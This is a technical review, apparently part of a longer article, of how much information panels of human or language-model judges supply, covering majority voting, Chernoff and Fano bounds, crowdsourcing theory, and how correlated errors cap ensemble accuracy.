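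The size of the combination loss is harder to trust. The team estimated that the 15 outputs of the mixed group together carried roughly 1.15 bits of information, about 2.4 times as much as the best single model, and that voting lost more than half of it. But six of the eight tasks have two possible labels, one has three and one has four, so the labels carry at most 1.2 bits on average. If the estimate were right, an ideal rule could get nearly everything correct from these outputs, yet none of the trained rules came close. The estimate is probably too high. A test set has far too few items to show how often each combination of 15 outputs occurs, so the team had to use an approximation.

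A combination loss also does not always reduce accuracy, and the loss of 0.076 bits in the three-judge example did not. An engineer who finds a large combination loss has a reason to try a better rule, but can only tell from the error rate whether accuracy could be improved.

### How much can a short verdict carry?

The format of a verdict limits how much information even a judge who never errs can report. A verdict with k possible values carries at most log₂ k bits, which is 1 bit for "yes" or "no" and 2.32 bits for a score from 1 to 5. The limit is lower if the judge uses some values more often than others. A judge who gives 60% of essays a 4, 30% a 5 and 10% a 3 supplies at most 1.30 bits per essay.

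This cap rarely matters for a yes/no target, because the target contains only one bit of information and fallible judges provide much less. A five-point scale can still help by showing how confident the judge is, much as the full vote count gives more information than the majority verdict.

The cap matters when the target has many values. Suppose a faultless judge knows an essay's true mark out of ten, all ten marks are equally common, and he must report the mark on a five-point scale. His report leaves out at least one bit of information about the mark. Fano's inequality then gives a minimum error rate of 13.5%, but counting shows that the minimum is at least 50%, because an aggregator that receives one of five scores can output at most five of the ten marks.

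Ten essays can be ranked in about 3.6 million ways, so identifying the correct ranking takes 21.8 bits of information if all rankings are equally likely. A judge who compares two essays at a time and makes no mistakes provides at most one bit per comparison, so guaranteeing the correct ranking takes at least 22 comparisons. If the judge is right only 80% of the time and makes independent mistakes, each comparison provides at most 0.278 bits. By Fano's inequality, getting the whole ranking right 95% of the time then takes at least 74 comparisons.

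Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA*, apply the cap to the longer outputs of language models. They study questions that require several linked facts from a supplied text, such as which film somebody adapted from a book by a given author. In a "single pass" the model writes its reasoning and its answer in one go. They call the uncertainty about the answer, given the question and the text, the task's demand β, and the entropy of the model's output its capacity C. Combining Fano's inequality with the cap, and assuming that all candidate answers are equally likely, they get

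accuracy ≤ (C + 1) / β

whenever β is greater than C + 1. Below that point the bound allows perfect accuracy, and above it the ceiling falls quickly, which they call an "accuracy cliff".

They tested this on 7,200 artificial questions that needed one to four facts from texts of 500 to 10,000 tokens (the word pieces that models read and write). Accuracy did fall steeply. When Alibaba's Qwen3-14B model reasoned step by step about four-fact questions, its F1 score, which gives credit for partly correct answers, dropped from 0.98 with the shortest texts to 0.09 with the longest. They also built a system that asks for one fact at a time, puts it into the question and discards the earlier reasoning. It averaged 0.86 on questions with two to four facts, compared with 0.73 for step-by-step reasoning in one pass.

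The theorem is correct, but it probably doesn't explain these failures. The supplied text contains every fact needed, so the question and the text together determine the answer, and the demand as the team defines it is zero. The team also assumed a formula in which demand grows with the length of the text and the number of facts, then fitted its parameters and the capacity to the observed scores, rather than measuring demand or capacity. For step-by-step reasoning, this gives a capacity of 131 bits and a demand of about 895 bits for the hardest questions. But a text of 10,000 tokens has only about 50 million passages of any length. Picking one takes at most 26 bits, which easily fits in an output of up to 4,096 tokens.

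The fitted curve is better read as a summary of how performance declines than as a true ceiling, because it allows a score of only 0.37 for four-fact questions with 4,000-token texts, and the model scored 0.49. The decline and the gain from splitting up the question are both real, but they seem to reflect how well the model finds and connects facts in a long text. A judge model that misreads a long answer has the same problem, and a longer verdict won't necessarily make it more accurate.

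## How many independent judges does a given accuracy need?

Suppose judges answer yes/no questions whose two answers are equally likely, and each judge is right 80% of the time and errs independently. An evaluator then needs 13 of them to bring its error rate below 1%. The oldest result behind such counts is from 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, analysed juries that decide by majority vote. In his model, a large enough jury is almost always right if the jurors err independently and each is right more than half the time. If the jurors are also equally accurate, the jury improves whenever it grows from one odd size to the next. If each juror is right less than half the time, the majority becomes less accurate as the jury grows.

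Adding two judges to a panel can change the verdict only when the panel has split by a single vote. Three judges who are each 80% accurate vote 2–1 for the right answer on 38.4% of items and 2–1 for the wrong one on 9.6%. Two more such judges correct a wrong 2–1 verdict if both are right, which happens 64% of the time, and overturn a right one if both are wrong, which happens 4% of the time. They correct the verdict on 6.1% of all items and make it wrong on 1.5%, so the error rate falls by 4.6 points, from 10.4% to 5.8%.

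| 80% judges | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority is wrong | 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.1% |

The table omits even-sized panels because adding one judge to an odd-sized panel doesn't make it more accurate. If a coin toss settles ties, four judges are exactly as accurate as three, and twelve as accurate as eleven. No other rule can beat these figures, since majority vote is the best way to combine judgements when all judges are equally good.

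### How fast does the error fall?

Herman Chernoff, a statistician, found in 1952 how to measure the speed at which error falls as independent evidence accumulates. At even odds, the best rule picks whichever answer makes the observed verdicts more likely. Its error rate is half the sum, over every possible set of verdicts, of the smaller of two probabilities, P(verdicts | yes) and P(verdicts | no). The smaller of two numbers a and b is never more than √(ab), and when the judges are independent this square root splits into one factor for each judge. For a judge who is right with probability p whatever the truth is, adding up the two possible verdicts gives the factor

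c = 2√(p(1−p))

and therefore m equally good judges satisfy

Bayes error ≤ ½ × cᵐ

The factor c is 0.6 for a 90% judge, 0.8 for an 80% judge (the match with the judge's accuracy is a coincidence) and 0.98 for a 60% judge. The Chernoff information, I = −ln c, is 0.223 for an 80% judge and 0.020 for a 60% judge.

This argument shows only that the error falls at least this fast. Gao and colleagues proved that it can't fall any faster in the long run. For m judges whose error rates are known, the best achievable error is

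exp(−(1 + o(1)) × m × I)

where I is the average over the judges and o(1) stands for a correction that vanishes as the panel grows. Earlier upper and lower bounds had matched only up to unspecified constants, which left the number of judges uncertain by the same constants.

Ignoring the correction and setting exp(−mI) to 1% gives ln(100)/I judges, or 21 judges with 80% accuracy. This is well above the exact count of 13, and the formula also overestimates the number at other levels of accuracy.

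| Each judge is right | Chernoff information | Judges for 1% error, from exp(−mI) | Judges for 1% error, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.020 | 226 | 133 |
| 70% | 0.087 | 53 | 31 |
| 80% | 0.223 | 21 | 13 |
| 90% | 0.511 | 10 | 5 |

Using the exponent alone overestimates the number of judges needed, because the actual error is exp(−mI) times a factor that is below one and shrinks roughly as 1/√m. With 13 judges, exp(−mI) is 5.5%, while the actual error is 0.7%, about an eighth of that. The square root arises because most errors come from close votes. When the majority of 13 judges is wrong, the vote is 7–6 in 82% of cases, and the number of ways to split a panel almost evenly is smaller than the total number of possible votes, 2ᵐ, by a factor that grows like √m.

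This factor changes so slowly that the exponent is still a good guide to how many more judges are needed to reduce the error further. A panel of 80% judges needs 13 members for 1% error, 21 for 0.1% and 31 for 0.01%. These steps are 8 and 10 judges, compared with the ln(10)/I = 10.3 that the exponent implies for each tenfold reduction. The exponent also works well for comparing kinds of judge. It is 0.223 for 80% judges and 0.020 for 60% judges, which suggests that about eleven 60% judges are needed for every 80% judge. The exact counts for 1% error, 133 and 13, give a ratio of about ten.

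### Panels with different kinds of judge

The general formula uses each judge's full table of error rates. It replaces √(ab) with a¹⁻ᵗbᵗ, where t is the value between 0 and 1 that gives the lowest bound. The lenient judge from the earlier table has a Chernoff information of 0.283, compared with 0.223 for the even-handed one. A large panel of lenient judges can therefore be about a fifth smaller than an even-handed panel with the same accuracy, as long as the aggregator gives the lenient judges' rejections more weight than their approvals.

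With more than two possible labels, the exponent is the one for the two labels that judges find hardest to tell apart. Suppose workers sort photographs into birds, huskies and wolves. They always recognise birds, but they mistake huskies for wolves, and wolves for huskies, 40% of the time. The exponent is then 0.020, the same as if they were sorting only huskies and wolves.

Gao and colleagues also calculated the exponent for majority voting, which equals I only if all judges are equally accurate. Suppose half of a large panel is right 90% of the time and the other half 60%. The best rule has an exponent of 0.266 per judge and majority voting has 0.168, so majority voting needs 58% more judges to reach the same low error rate. The best rule requires knowing which judges are better, or estimating this from their verdicts.

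### What did the earlier bounds establish?

Karger, Oh and Shah (2013), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, studied marketplaces such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where strangers do small tasks for a few cents each. People who post tasks there can't choose their workers or count on hiring a good one again. The paper measures a crowd's quality by q, the average of (2p − 1)² over the workers, where p is a worker's probability of being right. A worker who guesses contributes 0, one who is right 80% of the time contributes 0.36, and a perfect worker contributes 1. From 28 Mechanical Turk workers who compared colours, Karger and colleagues estimated a q of about 0.175, the same as if every worker were right 71% of the time.

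They proved that in the worst case, a crowd of quality q has to give at least

(1/2q) × ln(1/2ε)

answers per item for an error rate of ε, provided that q is at most 2/3. They also designed a method that needs no advance knowledge of the workers' reliability and manages with (32/q) × ln(2/ε) answers, if there are enough items. For q = 0.36 and 1% error, these formulas give 5.4 and 471 answers per item. A range that wide is no help in setting a budget. But both formulas are proportional to 1/q, which shows that a crowd of half the quality needs about twice as many answers.

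Majority voting can do much worse, because in the worst case it needs a number of answers proportional to 1/q². Suppose 4% of workers never err and the rest guess at random. This crowd has q = 0.04, the same as a crowd where everybody is right 60% of the time. A majority vote reaches 1% error with 133 answers per item in the 60% crowd, but needs about 3,400 in the mixed crowd because it gives guesses the same weight as the perfect workers' answers. Somebody who knew which workers were perfect would need only 96 answers, since they would err only when no perfect worker had answered, and then only half the time.

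*Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (Gao and Zhou, 2016; first version 2013) analyzes majority voting in a crowd where some workers are perfect and the rest guess. With n workers, the majority's error rate approaches zero only if the number of perfect workers grows faster than √n. If 100 of 10,000 workers are perfect, the majority is wrong on about 16% of items, even though the perfect workers alone would get everything right.

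Gao and Zhou also prove two lower bounds on the error of any method, one using average accuracy and the other using the average of (2p − 1)². The bounds were meant to show that error can't fall faster than exponentially, and their constants are very loose. For judges with 80% accuracy, neither bound rules out 1% error, even for the smallest panels covered, which have six and four judges respectively. The exact exponent from Gao, Lu and Zhou made it possible to compare panels numerically.

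These counts all assume that every item gets a fixed number of answers. Karger and colleagues show that asking extra workers only about doubtful items doesn't change the worst-case scaling with q and ε when workers can't be hired again. It can still reduce the number of judges by a constant factor, and the reduction is large when each judge is right 80% of the time. If the evaluator keeps asking until one answer leads by four votes, it uses 6.6 judges per item on average and is wrong 0.4% of the time. With a lead of three votes, it uses 4.8 judges and is wrong 1.5% of the time. Choosing between the two rules at random for each item, in the right proportion, gives 1% error with 5.7 judges on average, less than half of the 13 in a fixed panel. This is slower than using a fixed panel, because the judges have to answer one after another.

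### A bound from Fano's inequality

Imamura, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Analysis of Minimax Error Rate for Crowdsourcing*, apply Fano's inequality to crowdsourced labels. Their bound covers the Dawid-Skene model and its extensions. It allows some labels to be more common than others and some workers never to make certain mistakes, whereas they note that earlier analyses had excluded one or the other. For n items with K possible labels, the bound is

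error rate ≥ (R − ln 2 / n) / (n × ln K)

R replaces the uncertainty that remains after the verdicts. It is the entropy of the labels minus one term for each judge. Each term measures how differently that judge labels items with different true labels.

The wider scope makes the bound much weaker. At even odds, the term for an 80% judge is equivalent to 0.6 bits, more than twice the 0.278 bits that the judge supplies. With two or more such judges, R is negative and the bound rules out nothing. Even with no judges, the bound can't exceed 0.1% for 1,000 yes/no items, although blind guessing is wrong half the time. This happens because the proof bounds the chance of at least one mistake in the whole set, then counts that as only one wrong item out of n.

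Imamura and colleagues tested whether R could still be a useful guide. They fitted a model that sorts workers into groups whose members share the same error rates, and varied the maximum number of groups on three artificial and three real datasets. R and the observed error rate both tended to fall as the maximum rose. They compared the shapes of the curves in plots but gave no numerical measure of fit. R tends to fall whenever workers are split into finer groups, whether or not the labels improve, which probably explains part of the similarity.

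R can be estimated without an answer key, so one can choose the number of groups that minimizes it. Choosing it this way gave error rates of 6.8%, 11.1% and 16.4% on the three real datasets, compared with 8.1%, 24.1% and 18.5% for majority voting. The 24.1% is for bird photographs, each labelled by 39 workers. A majority vote of 39 independent, equally accurate workers would have that error rate only if each were right about 56% of the time, so some of these workers may have made the same mistakes, which the counts above don't allow for.

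### Why does counting information suggest only four judges?

If an evaluator is wrong on 1% of yes/no questions at even odds, its verdict carries at least 1 − h(0.01) = 0.919 bits. A judge with 80% accuracy supplies 0.278 bits, so the evaluator needs at least four independent judges (0.919/0.278 = 3.3). Four are not enough, however, because their combined verdict is wrong 10.4% of the time.

Most of the gap arises because the judges' information overlaps. Thirteen judges would supply 3.6 bits if their information added up, but the item contains only one bit, and together they supply 0.97. Nine judges together supply 0.916 bits, just short of the requirement, and ten supply 0.935, so a count that allows for overlap gives ten judges. The other three judges are needed because the Bayes error is higher than Fano's lower bound.

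The overlap is a consequence of asking every judge the same question. Lahouti and Hassibi (2016), in *Fundamental Limits of Budget-Fidelity Trade-off in Label Crowdsourcing*, ask how many answers per item would be enough if a question could cover several items at once. They treat the true labels of a large dataset as a message, the choice of questions as a code and the workers as noisy channels. Claude Shannon's theorems on communication then give the minimum number of answers per item. For yes/no questions at even odds, it is

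(1 − h(ε)) / (1 − h(0.2))

if workers are right 80% of the time. For 1% error this is again 3.3, but here the figure can be approached as the dataset grows, provided that workers answer the more complicated questions just as reliably.

A small code shows how such questions save answers. Suppose four exam answers need marking. The evaluator asks one ordinary question about each, and then three group questions:

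- Is the number of correct answers among 1, 2 and 4 odd?
- Is the number of correct answers among 1, 3 and 4 odd?
- Is the number of correct answers among 2, 3 and 4 odd?

If no judge errs, the group judgements agree with the individual ones. If the judge of answer 1 errs, the two group judgements that include answer 1 no longer match the individual ones, while the third still does. Every single mistake leaves a different pattern of mismatches, so the evaluator can find and correct it. This is a Hamming code, and it takes seven judgements. Asking three judges about each exam answer gives the same protection against a single mistake, but takes twelve.

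With 80% judges, seven judgements contain 1.4 mistakes on average, so this code is far too short. Only codes that span very many items get close to 3.3, and Lahouti and Hassibi's theorem doesn't specify how many. A NIPS referee of *Fundamental Limits of Budget-Fidelity Trade-off in Label Crowdsourcing* (2016) wrote that limits for finite datasets would be more useful. Another warned that the bound might be very loose, because an engineer can choose almost any code while a person can answer only certain kinds of question. The same referee added that a worker asked the same question twice will probably give the same answer, unlike a noisy line sent the same symbol twice.

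Lahouti and Hassibi also study a more natural type of question, in which a worker sees several photographs and groups those that show the same thing. With three photographs and two categories, only four groupings are possible, so the format excludes contradictory answers such as "A matches B and B matches C, but A doesn't match C". These questions take more work, and one with six photographs is worth at most about twice the price of one with three. An evaluator who pays per photograph may therefore save nothing by using the larger question.

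*Binary Classification with XOR Queries* (Kim and Chung, 2020) analyses odd-or-even questions like those in the Hamming example, but keeps the number of items per question, d, fixed as the dataset grows. If workers' error rates don't rise with d, the number of questions needed to get every label right is proportional to 1/d. For 1,000 items and workers who are 80% accurate, the paper's formula gives about 35 questions per item with d = 1 and about 12 with d = 3. *Parity Queries for Binary Classification* (2018) examines the same trade-off between the size and number of questions, and lets workers skip questions they are unsure about.

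Workers usually make more mistakes on harder questions, and Kim and Chung's formula shows how many are tolerable. If workers are right 80% of the time about single items, asking an odd-or-even question about three items is better only if they answer correctly more than 68% of the time. A worker who judges each of the three items separately, with an independent 20% chance of error on each, will answer correctly only 60.8% of the time. With two items, the worker would need to be right more than 72% of the time but would be right only 68% of the time, so it is better to ask such a worker about one item at a time.

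Yet Kim and Chung report that in a test on Mechanical Turk, the benefit of asking fewer questions outweighed the additional errors. This could happen if many mistakes come from lapses of attention that affect a whole question, because one question about three items gives a worker fewer chances to lapse than three separate questions.

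## What happens to the limit when judges share mistakes?

Thirteen judges who are each right 80% of the time bring the error rate below 1% if they err independently. Real judges often don't, because a common cause makes many of them wrong on the same item. A badly worded exam question can mislead most of the people who mark it, and language models that learned from the same web pages can repeat the same false claim.

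Suppose one exam answer in ten is deceptive, meaning that it looks right when it is wrong and wrong when it is right. Each judge is right on 87.5% of ordinary answers and 12.5% of deceptive ones, which makes 80% overall. If a thousand judges mark a correct ordinary answer, about 875 will approve it, but about 875 will also approve an incorrect deceptive answer. Adding judges makes the approval rate more precise, but it can't distinguish these two cases because their approval rates are the same. The best rule is to follow the majority, because ordinary answers are nine times as common as deceptive ones. Its error rate approaches 10% as the panel grows, but never falls below that.

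Turkmen and colleagues give a formula for what this costs. Let D be the feature that changes the judges' accuracy, here whether the answer is deceptive, and suppose D by itself gives no information about the target. Then

I(Y;J) = I(Y;J|D) − I(Y;D|J)

The first term on the right is the information the verdicts would give somebody who knew D. The second, which they call the "price of difficulty", is the part lost by not knowing D. For one judge in the example, the formula gives 0.456 − 0.178 = 0.278 bits. For an unlimited panel, it gives 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. The first term reaches 1 because somebody who knew which answers were deceptive could reverse the panel's votes on those and get everything right, so the loss from not knowing D grows with the panel.

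The truth is not always this hard to recover when judges share mistakes. If the judges are right on 85% of ordinary answers and 35% of deceptive ones, their accuracy is again 80%, and the majority of a large panel is again wrong on every deceptive answer. But 85% of judges approve a correct ordinary answer, while only 65% approve an incorrect deceptive one. Given these rates, an aggregator can treat 65% approval as a sign of deception and reject the answer. Its error rate approaches zero as the number of judges grows.

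### The effective number of votes

The loss from shared errors is easiest to calculate for averages. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied sources that each give a numerical estimate and whose errors may be related. They found that a set of dependent sources is as informative as some smaller number of independent ones.

In the simplest case, each of n estimates has an error variance of σ², and every pair of errors has the same correlation r. The variance of their average is

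σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

Independent estimates would need a panel of the following size to have the same variance:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

As n grows, this approaches 1/r but never exceeds it.

Suppose examiners mark essays out of 100, each with a standard error of 10 points, and their errors have a correlation of 0.25. The average of four examiners has a standard error of 6.6 points. The average of a thousand has a standard error of about 5, which four independent examiners would match. If the errors are normally distributed, no other way of combining the marks does better, because the average keeps all the information the marks contain about the essay. If true marks are also normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 15 points, one examiner provides 0.85 bits of information about the true mark and an unlimited number provide 1.66.

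Clemen (1987), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, looked at experts whose opinions are related because they share information. A correlation of 0.25 could arise if each examiner averaged four equally noisy clues, one of which everybody had seen. Averaging over examiners removes the errors in the private clues, but the error in the shared clue remains, with a weight of one quarter. Clemen and Winkler emphasised how quickly further sources can lose value, and *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991), a later note, describes their result as "surprising" in its subtitle.

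Aksu obtains the same formula for votes by matching the variance of the vote share. If r is 0.1, the vote share of a thousand-member committee varies about as much as that of ten independent voters, but the committee's error rate may differ from theirs. The table compares three panels of judges who are each 80% accurate, with a different common cause in each panel.

| When judges are right | Correlation of errors | Most effective votes | Majority error, unlimited panel | Best rule's error, unlimited panel |
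|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87.5% on most items, 12.5% on one in ten | 0.32 | 3.2 | 10% | 10% |
| 85% on most items, 35% on one in ten | 0.14 | 7.1 | 10% | 0% |
| 90% on half the items, 70% on the rest | 0.06 | 16 | 0% | 0% |

The panel in the last row never has more than 16 effective votes, yet its majority can become as reliable as anyone likes. Shared difficulty only slows it down, so that it needs 25 judges for a 1% error rate instead of 13. Aksu proves the general rule. If p(U) is the accuracy of each judge given the shared cause U, and exact ties at one half have probability zero, then the error rate of an ever larger majority approaches

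P(p(U) < ½)

Majority voting therefore has an error floor only if the shared cause can push the judges below chance. A measured correlation isn't enough to tell whether that happens, because one also has to know whether most of the panel is wrong on some items. Aksu concludes that unlimited improvement requires diverse errors. The middle row shows that this is true of majority voting but not of every way of using the votes.

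### A floor from one shared variable

Difficulty usually varies by degrees, and Turkmen and colleagues model it with a normal distribution. Every item has a value of U, which all judges share, and every judge j has a private value ξⱼ. All of these are independent standard normal variables, and they combine into a hidden score:

Zⱼ = √ρ U + √(1−ρ) ξⱼ

A judge with error rate ε errs when its score falls below the threshold τ = Φ⁻¹(ε), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For a judge that is right 80% of the time, τ is −0.842. A low U means a hard item, and the latent correlation ρ controls how much of each score comes from U. This construction, called a Gaussian copula, lets one set the judges' error rates and the strength of their dependence separately.

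The floor follows in a few steps. Once U has the value u, the judges err independently, each with probability

p(u) = Φ((τ − √ρ u) / √(1−ρ))

In a very large panel, the share of wrong votes is therefore almost exactly p(u). The majority is wrong when that share exceeds one half, which happens when τ − √ρ u is positive, or in other words when u is below τ/√ρ. Since U is standard normal, the probability of drawing such an item is

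error floor = Φ(τ / √ρ)

For 80% judges, this gives the following figures.

| Latent correlation ρ | Correlation of the errors | Two judges both wrong | Most effective votes | Error floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 5.7% | 9.5 | 3.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 8.7% | 3.4 | 11.7% |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 12.9% | 1.8 | 17.3% |

The latent correlation relates the hidden scores and is well above the correlation of the errors, which one calculates by marking each judge right or wrong and comparing the records. The floor formula uses the latent correlation as ρ, while the formula for the effective number of votes uses the error correlation. The two are easy to confuse, and Aksu's proof uses one symbol for both. Someone who put an error correlation of 0.29 into the floor formula would expect a floor of 6%, about half the correct 11.7%.

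Most of the achievable improvement comes from the first few judges. At a latent correlation of 0.5, a single judge is wrong 20% of the time, three judges 16.1% and eleven judges 13.2%. Adding more judges cannot bring the error rate below 11.7%. Eleven independent judges would be wrong 1.2% of the time.

To check the model, Turkmen and colleagues fitted a version with a separate correlation for each pair to the errors of 12 language models on medical questions. The fitted model reproduced how often each pair erred together because they had chosen the correlations to match those frequencies. A better test is how often three, six or nine models were wrong at once, and the simulated and actual frequencies were close there too. The floor formula makes the stronger assumption that all judges are equally accurate and all pairs equally correlated. It also assumes a normal U, which can take any value,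 so some items are always hard enough that most of the panel gets them wrong. By Aksu's condition, that is why every positive ρ produces a floor in this model.

### Can a better rule get below the floor?

Majority vote is the best possible rule in Turkmen and colleagues' model, but the reason they give, that the model is symmetric between "yes" and "no", isn't sufficient. The panel that is right on 85% of ordinary items and 35% of deceptive ones has the same symmetry, and its best rule beats majority vote. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, fill the gap by proving that, with equal correlations in the normal model, each additional "yes" vote makes "yes" more likely to be right. At even odds and with equally accurate judges, the best rule then has to be a majority vote.

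Li and Hai study committees that accept or reject proposals. Their model allows judges to have one accuracy and latent correlation on good proposals and another on bad ones. They prove that if both correlations are positive, every rule that uses only the votes has an error floor. An unlimited number of votes reveals the approval rate and nothing else. In the normal model, any approval rate between 0% and 100% can arise from a good proposal or a bad one, so some doubt always remains. At even odds and with equally costly mistakes, the lowest possible error is

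½ ∫ min(g_good(x), g_bad(x)) dx

where g_good and g_bad are the probability densities of the approval rate x for good and bad proposals.

When the correlations differ, the best rule can improve on majority voting, sometimes by rejecting proposals that nearly every judge approves. Suppose judges are right 80% of the time on both kinds of proposal, with a latent correlation of 0.2 on good proposals and 0.8 on bad ones. Good proposals then mostly get approval rates fairly near 80%, while bad proposals tend to get nearly unanimous votes for or against, because the judges are usually right or wrong together. In a very large panel, an approval rate of 80% implies odds of about 10 to 1 that the proposal is good, but an approval rate of 99% implies that it is slightly more likely to be bad. The best rule accepts proposals with approval rates between about 49% and 99% and rejects the rest. This lowers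 the error rate only slightly, from 10.2% under majority voting to 9.4%, and the rule depends heavily on the exact shape of the model.

Shared mistakes also weaken the protection a committee gets from requiring unanimity. If three judges each approve 20% of bad proposals and their errors are independent, all three approve 0.8% of them. If their errors have a latent correlation of 0.5, all three approve 5.0%.

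To test whether such calculations are useful in practice, Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on four tasks: checking claims against evidence, checking mathematical solutions, reviewing code and spotting false answers. They used half the items to estimate each model's approval rates and each pair's correlation, then predicted how committees would do on the other half. A committee accepted an item if at least k of its n members approved. The score counted wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, with the ratio of their weights varying from 0.25 to 4.

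Majority voting had an average loss of 60.25 on the study's scale. Choosing the threshold k to suit the costs, while assuming independent errors, reduced this to 52.50, and also accounting for correlations reduced it to 50.77. About four fifths of the improvement therefore came from considering the costs of mistakes, which requires no knowledge of correlations. Correlations mattered more for predicting the loss than for reducing it. Predictions that included them explained 96.7% of the variation in loss across committees, thresholds and costs, compared with 84.0% for predictions that assumed independence.

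### When dependence adds information

So far dependence has only done harm. Turkmen and colleagues show that it can also help, by splitting the information that a new judge adds into parts. Let J′ be the new judge's verdict and E′ the record of whether it is wrong, with J and E the same for the judges already on the panel. If the errors don't depend on the true answer, then

I(Y;J′|J) = I(Y;J′) − I(J′;J) + I(E′;E)

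The formula takes the information the new judge's verdicts give about the correct answer, subtracts the overlap between the new verdicts and the old ones, and adds the information the old judges' errors give about the new judge's errors. The table shows these three terms, in bits, when a second judge with 80% accuracy joins a first with the same accuracy.

| Items on which both are wrong | Own information | Overlap of verdicts | Link between errors | Information added |
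|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.278 | 0.029 | 0.073 | 0.322 |
| 4% (independent) | 0.278 | 0.096 | 0 | 0.182 |
| 12% | 0.278 | 0.366 | 0.153 | 0.065 |
| 20% (identical) | 0.278 | 1 | 0.722 | 0 |

Judges who never err together are better than independent ones, because they must be right whenever they agree, and only the items they disagree on are in doubt. The plus sign in the formula can mislead, as the rows with positively correlated errors show. A stronger link between errors adds information by itself, but when the judges are equally good, it also brings an even larger overlap between their verdicts.

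When judges differ in quality, positively correlated errors can help overall. Suppose the first judge is right 80% of the time. The second is right only half the time, and its mistakes include all of the first judge's. On its own, the second judge does no better than chance. But whenever the two disagree, which happens on 30% of items, the first must be right. The second judge therefore adds 0.118 bits of information, whereas a judge with the same accuracy and independent errors would add none. The best rule still follows the first judge every time, so the error rate stays at 20%, but a human checker can safely skip the 30% of items on which the judges disagree.

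*Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) constructs a more extreme case. It studies systems where one language model, the summarizer, reads the answers of several others and writes the final one. In the paper's example, one judge's verdicts are coin tosses, and another judge repeats them 90% of the time. The summarizer's own judgement is right exactly when the two judges agree. The judges' verdicts give no information about the target, either separately or together. But a summarizer that sees both verdicts can reverse its own judgement whenever they differ, and so always be right.

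The alternative is a pair of ordinary judges who are each right 80% of the time and err independently. This pair has higher accuracy, more disagreement between its members and more mutual information with the target, so any selection rule based on one of these measures will choose it over the perfect pair. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a summarizer with the ordinary pair would be right 80% of the time, but they mistakenly treat the summarizer's own opinion as worthless. That opinion is right whenever the two odd judges agree, which is 90% of the time, and combining it with the ordinary pair gives 92.8%. The example still works because this is below the 100% achieved with the perfect pair.

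Mutual information ranks the pairs correctly if the summarizer's opinion counts as one of the verdicts. A method that adds one judge at a time would still choose the wrong judges, because each of the two odd judges adds no information until the other is included.

### Choosing judges by mutual information

If judges err independently, and each is equally reliable on "yes" and "no" items, the best panel of k judges consists of the k most accurate. Turkmen and colleagues prove this with the data processing inequality. A judge who is right 60% of the time is equivalent to an 80% judge with each verdict flipped with probability 1/3, so replacing the 80% judge with the 60% one can only lose information.

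When judges' errors are correlated, the most accurate judges may be near copies of each other, and finding the best panel can require comparing every possible one. Turkmen and colleagues instead use a greedy method, which starts with the judge who has the most information about the target and repeatedly adds the one who contributes the most new information, I(Y;J′|J). They show that this method achieves at least 63% of the best possible value for the information the panel would supply if each item's difficulty were known. There is no such guarantee for the information the panel actually supplies.

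The experiments tested the method on three datasets. MedMCQA has medical exam questions and MMLU has questions from 57 subjects, and both were converted into true/false items. IMDB has film reviews to classify as positive or negative. The experiments used 80% of the items to estimate the information and fit the aggregator, and the other 20% to measure errors. One baseline picked the most accurate models. Another, called mRMR, took each model's own information and subtracted the overlap between its verdicts and those of other models, but did not account for the link between their errors.

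On MedMCQA, the greedy method did best with five models, which together were wrong 16.3% of the time. The five most accurate models together were wrong 17.0% of the time, about the same as the best single model, GPT-5-chat. Four of those five came from OpenAI, whereas the greedy panel included models from Alibaba, Moonshot and Google. The mRMR baseline's error rate levelled off at about 17.3%. By its third choice it had picked GPT-4.1-nano, which is right only 67% of the time, to add variety. On MMLU, six models chosen greedily were wrong 14.1% of the time, compared with 14.9% for the six most accurate. The gains on IMDB were small because the models were already right on 91% to 96% of reviews and mostly failed on the same ones.

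An improvement of 0.7 points on MedMCQA is about 12 items in a test set of roughly 1,670. It is an average over 30 combinations of settings and data splits, so it probably isn't luck, but it is modest for five times the cost of one model.

The information is hard to estimate because a panel of k judges has 2ᵏ possible vote patterns, and the method requires the frequency of each pattern for each true answer. With all 13 models on MMLU, there are 8,192 patterns and only 8,000 labelled items. The aggregator has the same problem, and it defaults to "true" for any pattern missing from its training data. Its error rate with all 13 models was 17.1%, higher than with six models or with the best model alone. Adding judges can't raise the Bayes error, so this increase comes from the shortage of labelled items. Turkmen and colleagues link the levelling-off in their results to the floor for correlated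 judges, but these curves can't separate the floor from estimation error.

With few labels, noise can also look like information. If five judges toss coins on 400 labelled items, the information estimated from the raw frequencies will on average be about 0.06 bits, although the true value is zero. That is more than the 0.021 bits that two 60% judges really added to a 90% judge in the earlier panel. An evaluator without thousands of labels may do better with a simpler model of the judges, such as one accuracy per judge and one correlation per pair. For ten judges, this model needs 55 numbers, while the raw frequencies have to cover 1,024 patterns of votes.

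Zhang and colleagues measure what the summarizer does instead of estimating information. They used 400 labelled questions to select five answers from 40 combinations of model and prompt. Their most thorough method repeatedly added the model that most improved the summarizer's accuracy. The resulting system answered 65.4% of five-option mathematics competition problems correctly, compared with 37.7% when the summarizer read the five individually most accurate answers, which came mainly from one or two models.

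Much of that gap comes from the weak baseline. A summarizer that read all 40 answers in shortened form was right 65.8% of the time, and a weighted vote over the 40 answers, without a summarizer, was right 64.4%. On the other two benchmarks, the method was one to two points more accurate than the summarizer that read all the answers. Making the selection also took 16,000 calls to the summarizer, which is worthwhile only if the same panel then answers many more questions.

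## How much information do real panels of judges carry?

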